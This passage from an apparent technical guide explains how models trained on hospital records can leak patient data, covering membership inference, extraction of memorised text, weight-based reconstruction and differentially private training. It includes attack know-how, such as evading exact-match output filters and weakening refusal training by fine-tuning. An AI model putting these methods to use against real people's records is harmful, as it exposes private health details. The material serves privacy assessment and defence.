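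An attacker can also combine evidence from different documents. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 documents, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.99. A man with a chronic illness may have 20 letters in the training data, and an attacker who holds all of them could learn much more than the result for one letter suggests. The hospital should measure the risk for each patient as well as for each document. The attacker would still need suitable comparison documents, because averaging does not remove the model's general improvement on kidney patients. In the experiment, a group of 13 scientific papers that nobody had inserted looked like members more than 99.9 per cent of the time when compared with Stack Exchange posts.

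The hospital also cannot rely on later training to remove the traces. After the researchers put both models through the institute's full procedure for turning OLMo into a chatbot, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

### Attacks that use the weights

All these attacks need only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. A query service can hide these probabilities, but anyone who has the weights can calculate them exactly. Researchers disagree about whether having the weights helps a membership attacker in any other way.

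The theory that the loss alone is enough dates from 2019 and depends on an idealised account of training. In 2024, Anshuman Suri, Xiao Zhang and David Evans argued that it does not hold for the step-by-step method developers actually use to train networks, and that the best possible attack needs the weights.

Looking inside a model has so far given attackers little practical advantage, and Jebreel and Sánchez describe the gains as marginal and occasional. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, covers a newer attack called memTrace, which looks for signs of membership in a language model's internal calculations, such as how strongly it connects one word with another. Banaei and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind. A test that uses only outputs is therefore a sensible start for the hospital, but it cannot rule out a stronger attack on the model file.

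### From error rates to probabilities

An attack's error rates do not by themselves tell an insurer how likely it is that a flagged person was a patient. That also depends on how many of the people it checks were in the training data:

probability that a flag is correct = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of candidates who were in the training data, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 1 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent. If half the candidates were in the data, a flag is correct about 91 per cent of the time. If the insurer instead checks all 500,000 people in the region, of whom 5,000 were in the data, the attack flags 50 of those 5,000 and 495 other people, so a flag is correct only about 9 per cent of the time.

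The table gives the same calculation for two of the results from Banaei and colleagues, both at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Share of candidates in the training data | Attack with rates of 1% and 0.1% | Document inserted once (TPR 3.8%) | Paper inserted eight times (TPR 79%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 30% | 90% |
| 1% | 9% | 4% | 44% |

The insurer's probability of 50 in 545, or 0.092, is just above the medicines agencies' limit of 0.09. A neighbour who already thought it equally likely that the man had been a patient there or somewhere else would reach 0.91 with the same attack on the same file. An attacker who starts with a probability of 10 per cent is over the limit even without the attack. The hospital must therefore decide what attackers already know before applying the limit to a model. It could instead report how much the attack multiplies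 the odds, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, or 10 in this example.

An authority could reasonably decide this case either way, because the EDPB does not specify how much confidence an attacker needs. The insurer has 545 names and doesn't know which 50 are right, so it resembles the attacker in the EDPB's Example 20, who infers one salary correctly but can only guess whose it is. But the EDPB also says that an attacker needs only enough confidence to distinguish people and treat them differently, not perfect accuracy or absolute certainty. The insurer could make money by charging all 545 people more, because they are nine times as likely as the average resident to have been patients, even though most of them were not.

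A few of the flagged people can also be much more exposed than the average for the whole group. If the man's own likelihood ratio is 10,000, someone who first thought there was a 1 per cent chance that he was in the data should now be 99 per cent sure of it. Unlike the attacker in Example 20, this person knows which answer to trust.

An outsider, though, can't easily tell how far to trust a high ratio. In many experiments, researchers choose the cut-off using the target model's own training data, which an attacker wouldn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez chose it from reference models alone, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent. On their image classifier with protection against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033 per cent and varied widely. When 10 per cent of candidates were members, 91 per cent of the candidates flagged as members were correctly identified, but this fell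 to 67 per cent when only 1 per cent were members.

### Whether membership is a disclosure

Membership usually reveals very little when a model was trained on a crawl of the public web. If an attacker shows that a man's blog post was in the training data, the attacker learns that a developer copied a public page, which may matter for copyright but seldom reveals a secret about the man. If a model was trained on patient records from a clinic that treats only one disease, membership can reveal that a person has that disease.

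The EDPB considers both direct and indirect harm. Its Example 18 illustrates direct harm, with someone working out from a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club that Alex is a member. The harm is indirect if an attacker who has all of a man's record except the admission date tries every date of the year to see which version looks most like a training record.

Jebreel and colleagues argue that regulators overestimate the danger. They consider membership inference a genuine threat only if all of the following conditions hold:

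- **Sensitive data.** The training data cover a whole population, the facts the attacker already knows leave only one possible value for the secret, and it is plausible that the attacker knows those facts.
- **No overfitting.** The model's accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on its training data than on new data.
- **A competitive model.** Its accuracy is within 5 per cent of the best available.
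- **Reliable flags.** At least 95 per cent are correct when 10 per cent of candidates are members.
- **Reasonable cost.** An attack that costs as much as training the model is disproportionate.

A review of 13 attacks on classifiers covered 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 produced reliable flags, and no attack met the last four conditions together. LiRA, for example, was reliable on most datasets but needed 32 to 256 additional models.

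The first condition leads to what Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. If the data cover everyone in a population, membership is no secret. If they don't, the man can plausibly deny that a matching record is his, because it might belong to someone similar. This argument is good when the attacker knows only his age, sex and postcode, but much weaker when the attacker has a long discharge letter that fits nobody else. And if every patient in the data has Fabry disease, showing that he is in the data reveals his diagnosis, even if hundreds of other people with the disease are missing from it. Jebreel and colleagues themselves use the example of a model trained on patients with HIV or cancer.

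Their demand that the attacker's knowledge be plausible is harder to answer, since someone who has the full letter usually knows the diagnosis already. But an insurer might have his prescriptions and laboratory results without the diagnosis. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) notes that attackers can easily target a subgroup, such as people with a particular diagnosis, and that attacks can succeed with much less knowledge than theoretical analyses assume. Those analyses deliberately make strong assumptions. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), the attacker knows the target's attributes and every other person's complete record, and the only unknown is whether the target is in the database.

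The conditions about overfitting and accuracy are fair criticisms of the research. Of the 37 combinations for which Jebreel and colleagues could measure overfitting, 27 used overfitted models. Researchers have tested few good models, so they have not shown that good models are safe. A hospital may also publish a mediocre model, especially for a rare disease with little training data.

The last two conditions are stricter than European law. The EDPB does not require an attacker to be right 95 per cent of the time, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that less reliable flags can provide leads for further investigation. The legal test also depends on whether someone is reasonably likely to bear the cost of an attack, regardless of how that cost compares with the developer's. If the hospital spent €300 on training its model, an insurer could train 256 similar models for €76,800, or train fewer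 for a weaker attack.

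## Extraction and reconstruction of training records

To use a membership attack on the man with Fabry disease, an insurer must already hold his record. In an extraction attack, the attacker obtains text or facts from the model that they didn't already have. Extraction does more harm but is more difficult. In some experiments, Morris and colleagues could extract nothing from models on which a membership attack scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that cannot extract anything from its model therefore cannot conclude that the model has retained nothing.

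### Completing a record from its opening

The usual extraction test requires a copy of the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from that data and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the simplest version of the test uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable one.

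The first attackers had no copy of the training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce training passages, some with personal details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted far more, including from ChatGPT. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats attacks like these as a loose lower bound on what a model has memorised, and the test that prompts a model with the real openings of training passages as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover.

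However, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that greedy decoding can miss memorised text. On one passage, the model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row, then second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the training text. Sampling at random instead from the 40 most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole continuation.

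### The chance of appearing within n samples

An attacker can try the same opening many times. If one attempt produces the passage with probability p, then:

probability of at least one appearance in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 0.001 probability of producing the passage, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). About 3,000 attempts raise the chance to 95 per cent.

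Someone who has both the weights and the passage can calculate p without generating any text, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying together the probabilities of the 50 tokens in the second half. For p to reach 0.001, those tokens need a typical probability of about 0.87, which is very high for ordinary prose. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider compare n with the number of attempts an attacker can make, and use rate limits to keep that number below n, but a hospital that publishes its weights cannot limit anyone's attempts.

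The formula shows how often the right text appears, but not whether the attacker would recognise it among invented versions. Phone and card numbers are more exposed because an attacker can often check them elsewhere.

A long passage can also have a tiny probability even when a sensitive detail in it is likely given the preceding text. Suppose the man's admission date is the last of 50 tokens, and the model gives the date a probability of 0.62 and each of the other 49 tokens 0.4. The probability of the whole passage is 0.4^49 × 0.62, or about 2 in 10^20, so the model will almost certainly never generate it in full. But an attacker who can supply the text up to the date will get the right date 62 per cent of the time. The hospital should therefore calculate the probability of sensitive details separately.

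### Memory or predictability

A model can also produce a training passage because the passage is easy to predict. In the most extreme case, the tester asks the model to repeat a passage given in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried this with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 passages from outside the training data, and the model copied both groups equally often. They found the same flaw in a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a given sentence. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a sentence that a basketball player said long after the model's training ended.

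They therefore compare training passages with similar text that the model has never seen. For the language model OLMo 2 32B, they took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cut-off. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones (the false positive rate), so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be good prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so long matches are much better evidence of memorisation. The false positive rates may be too low because the comparison entries are more recent than the training entries, a flaw that also undermined early membership benchmarks.

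To judge a single passage, Cooper and colleagues rank its probability among those of the unseen passages, which serve as controls:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

Suppose the hospital holds back 199 discharge letters and the man's letter scores higher than all of them. His p-value is 1/200, which is good evidence of memorisation if the hospital picked him in advance. If the hospital tests all 5,000 patients at this level, it should expect about 25 false alarms even if the model has memorised nobody. It would then have to examine the flagged patients individually, for instance by retraining without their data.

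Morris and colleagues are more sceptical about extraction. When they trained models on large text collections without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, and they attributed all the remaining extractions to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues object that some of the unseen passages may have been near-copies of training passages, and that the failure of one method doesn't show that others would fail. The Wikipedia results support Cooper and colleagues, since a model that had memorised nothing should not complete long training passages so much more often than other text. But Morris and colleagues are right that a match alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

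### Books inside open-weight models

Books are useful for studying extraction because researchers can compare a model's output with a long, known text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated the model's probability of producing the book's next 50 tokens, and counted those tokens as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

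Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from the whole book collection, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Text that the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of producing as a continuation made up 91 per cent of the first Harry Potter book but 0.4 per cent of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book, and the researchers only had to add chapter headings where it would otherwise have stopped. Likewise, a model trained on patient records could have a low average rate of memorisation but still have memorised a few patients' records in full.

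The result also depends on how much of the original text the attacker can enter as a prompt. The extracted passages covered about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when the prompts were 50 tokens long, and nearly 80 per cent when they were 800 tokens long. A hospital that tests its model with only the first line of each letter could therefore miss text that could be extracted by a patient's family doctor, who has most of the letter.

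A search for exact matches misses many passages that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits. The method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of the final ones that fall within that limit. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the extraction rate was 0.61 per cent with greedy decoding and exact matching, and 2.57 per cent with the new method. The higher figure is a lower bound, because the search can discard continuations that would have counted.

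Memorised text is not always practical to extract. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues set a separate memorisation threshold for each book by comparing it with a recent book by the same author that the model could not have seen. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3 per cent word for word. The least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The hospital could dismiss such an attack as disproportionate effort, but not one that directly targets the admission date.

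Cooper and colleagues also tested their near-match method on emails from the energy company Enron, using Pythia models, whose weights can be downloaded. In the larger models, the exact wording accounted for much more of the extraction probability. Models can retain facts about people without retaining any exact wording. In Wen and Li's experiment, models without web access named some interviewees from a description.

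### How few bits a secret needs

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by compression. A token with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to encode, so text that a model predicts well takes up little space. They count the bits that a model saves compared with a reference model that stands for general knowledge. For the hospital, the reference could be a model trained without the patient's data:

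| Detail | Bits without the patient's data | Bits with it | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission on 3 March (0.3% without, 62% with) | 8.4 | 0.7 | 7.7 bits |
| Metformin for a diabetic (71% in both) | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

At 3.6 bits per weight, storing the man's admission date would take the capacity of about two weights, and storing the dates for all 5,000 patients would take about 11,000 of the one billion weights in the hospital's model. A model can therefore have room for the most sensitive sentence in each letter even if its developer shows that it is far too small to store its training data in full. Training with less precise numbers barely reduces this capacity. Halving the number of bits used to store each weight lowered it only from 3.83 to 3.51 bits per weight on average.

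Publishing only a small part of the model is not enough either. Developers often fine-tune with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train without changing the original model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter for a 1.5-billion-weight model stored at least 2.00 bits of random data per adapter weight. At that rate, an adapter with one million weights could hold the admission dates of all the hospital's patients many times over.

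### Models trained on health records

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to help with diagnosis. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the US legal term for health data tied to identifying details such as names and dates. Reviewers who read 200 outputs found another 98 cases of potentially sensitive content, such as family relationships and details of treatment. Some of these details may match the records by chance, since common first names and recent years are easy to predict.

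Comparing Me-LLaMA with the original model gives a better idea of what medical training adds. On a collection of hospital notes, Me-LLaMA 13B reproduced runs of 30 tokens at a rate of 15.32 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent for the general-purpose Llama 2 7B. Me-LLaMA is nearly twice as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain a 150-fold difference.

The most informative experiment for the hospital is by Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They trained a nine-billion-weight model for three passes over 378,035 clinical notes about 26,948 patients, with names left in. They then asked it to write a note about a patient, varying what the attacker knew about that patient. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it.

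In the table, the AUC measures how well the attack separates patients with a diagnosis from those without it, averaged over the six diagnoses. The last column shows how much higher the AUC was for patients in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | AUC | Gain from being in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
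| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Someone who knows only public facts about a patient learns almost nothing from the model, but someone who has the details in an appointment reminder, such as a spouse who finds it, could extract much more. With those details, 96 per cent of the generated notes contained at least one run of 30 tokens from the patient's own notes, and the copied text in these came from 2.8 different notes on average. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

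When the model produced an HIV diagnosis in response to these details, the diagnosis was correct every time, but this overstates how far an attacker could trust it. Nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with 1 per cent of the patients in the training data. As in membership inference, a larger share of positive results is wrong when true cases are rare.

Some of the gain may also come from inference. Ronaghi and colleagues matched the two groups on age, sex and number of notes, but not on doctor or practice. If the model learned from other patients' notes that a certain doctor treats many people with HIV, the doctor's name would help it guess correctly. This would inflate the gain if the comparison patients mostly went to practices that the model had not seen.

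Some copied text reveals little about an individual patient. When the model had the appointment details, 36 per cent of the tokens it copied belonged to standard phrases such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". Of the copied passages, 45 per cent also occurred in other patients' notes. A hospital that counts all copied text will therefore exaggerate the leak. Counting only copied text will also miss a diagnosis that the model reveals in new words.

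Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, found a way to rule out medical guesswork. They used canaries, which are records or labels planted in the training data so that testers can measure how well an attack finds them. At the end of each patient's record they added a label, A or B, assigned at random. No medical knowledge can predict the label, so a model that regularly gets it right must have memorised it. For each patient they calculated:

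memorisation score = 2 × probability of the correct label − 1

A score of 0 means no preference and 1 means certainty about the correct label. Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained a small model on 1,000 patients, and the average score was 0.969 for these patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others. The model was often very confident about the other patients too, but was wrong as often as right. A confident answer therefore does not prove that the model memorised a patient's data, and an attacker may first have to establish that the patient was in the training data. The experiment was meant only to check that the method works when memorisation is certain, so the scores do not measure how much an ordinary medical model would leak.

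### What raises the risk

Models tend to memorise repeated text, which is common in hospital records because doctors often copy text from one note into the next. Of the revealing, patient-specific passages that Ronaghi and colleagues' model reproduced, 37.5 per cent occurred in more than one of the patient's notes.

Larger models memorise more, but the choice of data and the training method can matter as much as size. In the near-match experiments on *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues extracted 240 sequences from the version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights and 4,324 from the version with 70 billion. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of the novel *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B, which is similar in size, had memorised about 4 per cent.

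Tests for memorized records can easily miss unusual patients. When Tonekaboni and colleagues let a model of structured health records generate freely, it produced rare medical codes less often than they occurred in the training data. A hospital could generate thousands of notes without seeing Fabry disease, even if the model would reproduce a patient's history for somebody who typed in that diagnosis. Testing for leaks about rare patients therefore requires prompts about those patients.

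Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand case notes also raises the risk, and later training does not reliably remove what the model has memorised. Li and colleagues found that models retained up to 87 per cent of what they had memorised from medical texts after learning a new medical task.

### What deduplication and filters can do

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. The hospital can delete 10 of the 11 copies of the man's discharge letter and greatly reduce the risk that the model memorises it. A program that looks for identical files will miss copies with a different date or address, so the hospital should also search for near-duplicates. Even then, 20 letters about his illness may state the same diagnosis in different words. Removing this repetition would delete most of his history, which the hospital wants the model to learn from. Deduplication also leaves one copy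 of each letter, and a model can memorise text that appears only once in its training data.

An output filter, applied after training, checks the model's answer against a list of protected passages or for patterns such as phone numbers, and blocks any match before the user sees it. A filter that looks only for exact copies is easy to evade. In the experiments on *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-matches added 1,606 extractable sequences for the largest model, and 1,289 of these could not have appeared word for word under the sampling method that Cooper and colleagues used. Often the only difference from the book's text was a space next to a dash. A better filter allows for small changes, but may still let through a paraphrase that reveals that someone had an abortion.

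Filters protect a service because every answer passes through the provider's computers. The weights turn text into probabilities, and the filter is a separate program that runs afterwards. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out, or ignore generated text and read the probabilities of all 366 possible admission dates. The hospital could not safely publish the filter with the model, because the filter's list of protected passages would contain patient records. Even a scrambled list would let an attacker test guesses until one was blocked.

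Developers can also train a model to refuse requests for personal data. This changes the weights, but Ronaghi and colleagues point out that the training might either suppress the copying of notes or make the model more willing to answer questions about a patient. A recipient can weaken the refusals with further training.

### Calculating records from the weights alone

Nolte and colleagues note that some models store training records directly. A nearest-neighbour classifier diagnoses a new patient by finding the most similar earlier patients, so its file has to contain their data. Support vector machines, another common type of classifier, can keep the records closest to the boundary between two diagnoses, and these often belong to unusual patients. A hospital that published such a file would be publishing part of its patient table, and an attacker could read the records without running the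 model.

A neural network stores no such table, but simple algebra can recover a record if the attacker sees the weights before and after one training step. Take a network whose first layer adds up a patient's values, each multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. If the hospital trains on a single patient, the step changes the weights and the constant as follows:

change in weight = −step size × error signal × patient's value

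change in constant = −step size × error signal

Dividing the first line by the second gives the patient's value. With a step size of 0.01, an error signal of 2 and a patient aged 46, the weight for age changes by −0.92 and the constant by −0.02, and −0.92 / −0.02 = 46. The attacker can do the same for every laboratory value without knowing the error signal.

If the step uses two patients, aged 46 and 70, with equal error signals, the division gives their average, 58, rather than either patient's age. After thousands of steps on 5,000 patients, no single division can separate the patients' effects on the weights. But a network has many weights, and each is another clue to the records. An attacker can search for a set of records that would explain all the weights together. Researchers have reconstructed training data from some classifiers this way.

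The search is most likely to succeed when the network is large relative to its training data and the attacker knows how the developer trained it. The language-model studies of books, Wikipedia and clinical notes all used prompts and probabilities, not this kind of calculation. The hospital therefore has little evidence about how well reconstruction would work on its own model, and good results in a prompting test would not provide it.

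### Private records, published facts and good guesses

A correct statement about a person can come from their private record, from something widely published, or from a general pattern. All three look the same in the model's output, and the EDPB's with-and-without comparison helps to distinguish them. The result depends on what the tester removes, because the hospital's model began as a public model with its own training data. Suppose a politician has spoken publicly about her kidney transplant and was also a patient at the hospital. The probabilities might be:

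| Statement | Hospital's model | Without the person's hospital data | Without any data about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's admission on 3 March | 62% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| The politician's transplant | 90% | 88% | 1% |
| The diabetic's metformin | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The man's date is a leaked private record, and the metformin prescription is a guess from general patterns, but the politician's case needs both comparisons. Her hospital record adds almost nothing to what the public model had already learned from news reports, so the hospital did not leak her transplant. The weights still contain information about her, though, and whether that makes the weights personal data depends on how broadly authorities interpret the exception for general knowledge. The hospital can remove its own records and retrain, but it would struggle to remove every news report from the public model's training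 data.

In the books study, Microsoft's Phi 4 reproduced several passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, although it had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. The passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A tester who didn't know this might have concluded that the model had memorised Coates's book.

A guess can also be mistaken for memorisation. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested one record with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30 per cent of its continuations. They regarded this as sound medical reasoning. In another case, the prompt described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had visited the emergency department, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of continuations. They flagged this as possible memorisation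 because the prompt contained no clear sign of alcohol abuse. But alcohol does cause falls, and finding out whether the prediction came from the patient's record would require a comparison with a model trained without it.

A model's prediction can also combine memorised data with general patterns. Suppose a model would give a woman a 40 per cent probability of depression from general patterns alone, but training on her record raises the figure to 75 per cent. A medical reader might consider the prediction reasonable, and a search for copied text would find nothing. Yet an employer might ignore the first figure and act on the second.

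## Mathematical guarantees from differentially private training

Attack tests measure one person's influence on a model after training. A developer can also limit that influence in advance by training with differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It sets a proven limit on how much one person's data, or one record, can change the output of a process, in this case the trained weights. According to Brännvall and colleagues, it appears to suit releases that nobody can withdraw, because the limit holds whatever the recipient knows or does.

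### What the definition limits

Because training involves random choices, differential privacy compares how likely each outcome is with and without one person's data. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only by one person's data, and any set of outcomes S:

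P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. Suppose the hospital trains on everyone except the man with Fabry disease, and 1 in 1,000 training runs happens to produce a model that strongly favours 3 March as his admission date. At ε = 2, adding his record can raise that rate by a factor of at most e^ε (about 7.4), to 7.4 in 1,000, plus δ.

Delta (δ) allows for rare outcomes that break the limit, and it has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. A process that published each patient's record with probability 1/5,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0002, but on average it would expose one of the hospital's 5,000 patients.

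D and D′ are the same two datasets as in the EDPB's with-and-without comparison, and M is the process that the EDPB calls A. Differential privacy limits the difference between the two results for every person and every inference at once, whereas a tester compares them for one person and one inference at a time. The hospital would therefore not need to train thousands of models to check all its patients. The limit also holds after later processing, so someone who downloads the weights cannot learn more about a record from the file than the limit allows, even by training the weights further, merging them or inventing a new attack.

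### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, an unusual record can change the weights much more than a routine one. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), prevents this by changing each training step:

1. Select each record for the step at random, with a fixed probability.
2. Calculate the record's gradient, which is the list of changes to the weights that the record calls for.
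3. Clip the gradient by shrinking it to a fixed maximum length, c, if it is longer.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to the total for every weight. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × c.
5. Move the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

If the clipping threshold c is 1 and the man's discharge letter has a gradient of length 20, clipping divides the gradient by 20. This reduces its length to 1, the same limit that applies to a letter about a broken wrist. The noise added next makes it hard to tell whether his letter was used in training.

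Steinke and colleagues give an approximation in which the privacy loss is proportional to the number of training steps and to the square of the probability that a record takes part in a step, and inversely proportional to the square of the noise level, σ. Large datasets help because each record takes part less often and the same noise is spread over more records. Google's VaultGemma, the largest openly released language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, averaged 517,989 text sequences per step. A hospital with 5,000 patients and one record per patient could use at most 5,000 records per step. The same noise would then be about 100 times as large relative to the average gradient, and each patient would take part in every step, which would require still more noise for the same ε.

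### How sure an attacker can become

When δ is close to zero, ε limits how far the weights can shift an attacker's belief that someone was in the training data. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

highest possible odds after seeing the weights = e^ε × odds before

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
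|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

At ε = 2, a neighbour who thought the man equally likely to have been a patient at this hospital or elsewhere could become at most 88 per cent sure that it was this hospital. At ε = 8, the limit is above 99.9 per cent.

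The hospital could choose ε to keep an attacker's belief within the medicines agencies' limit of 0.09. For an attacker who starts at 1 per cent, the odds may then rise by a factor of at most:

(0.09 / 0.91) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 9.8

The natural logarithm of this is about 2.28, so the hospital would need an ε no higher than that. For an attacker who starts at 5 per cent, ε would have to be about 0.63 or less. No ε is low enough for an attacker who starts at 10 per cent, because that is already over the limit. The same ε can therefore meet the limit for a stranger but not for an acquaintance, so no single value means that the weights are anonymous. A high ε doesn't prove that the weights are personal data, because the table shows the most an attacker could learn, and the actual leakage may be much smaller.

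The limit also depends on what the attacker wants to know. An insurer who already knows that the man was a patient might want his admission date. To infer it, the insurer must distinguish between models trained on different versions of his record. Getting from one version to another takes two changes, removing a record and adding a different one, so the odds can rise by a factor of e^ε twice. At ε = 2, the combined factor is about 55, which could raise the insurer's belief in the correct date from 0.3 to 13 per cent. *Beyond Membership* (2025) shows this effect in experiments with specially designed training contributions, which measured more leakage than the limit for adding or removing one record would permit.

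Repeated releases weaken the guarantee too. If the hospital publishes a new model every year, each trained on the same patients with ε = 2, the ε values add up to 8 after four years.

### A letter, a sequence or a person

The definition speaks of one person's data, but developers often apply it to a smaller unit, such as a document. Suppose the hospital trains with ε = 2 per letter, and the man has 20 letters in the data. In the worst case his own ε is the sum:

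ε for a person = number of units about them × ε per unit

For a patient with 20 letters, ε is 40, which permits almost any change in belief about him. The hospital could lower his overall ε to 2 by setting the value per letter to 0.1, or it could make the patient the unit of privacy by combining the gradients of all his letters before clipping them. Either way, the noise has to hide all of his letters rather than just one, which makes the model less accurate.

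The unit of protection can be a single record or all of one person's records, and the two can differ greatly in size. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses about 80,000 emails from 148 Enron employees, an average of about 540 each, and protects each employee as one unit. If each email were the unit instead, an illness that someone mentioned in 50 emails would be spread across 50 separately protected units.

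Even when each employee is treated as a unit, the guarantee for a mailbox covers only its owner. If a colleague writes about the owner's illness, that email belongs to the colleague's unit, so the owner's guarantee doesn't cover it. As with the EDPB's comparison, the developer has to find mentions of a person in other people's data, such as the sister's medical notes, or show that they reveal little.

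### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and several short documents can share one. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For text that fills one sequence and occurs seven times, the worst-case ε is 14, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of 1.2 million.

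No developer appears to have released a larger language model trained privately from scratch since then, and Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*, the model's product page, describes only a one-billion-weight version. Privacy made the model much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, its non-private counterpart. Its scores are closer to those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test (per cent correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
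|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google detected no memorisation in its differentially private Gemma model when it ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about one million training passages, even counting near-matches. The other Gemma models all reproduced some passages.

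In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that under the guarantee, the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many training sequences but essentially cannot supply one that appears in only a single sequence. They recommend per-user protection where developers can tell which data belong to whom, which is hard with web text but easy with patient records.

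VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each training sequence separately and doesn't cover text repeated across sequences. Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this weakness in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model with a similar training recipe. In one case, VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that a model could hardly guess from general patterns. Diwan and colleagues could not inspect Google's training data, so they don't know how often each passage appeared in it. Their result doesn't contradict the guarantee, but someone whose details appear on dozens of web pages cannot rely on that guarantee.

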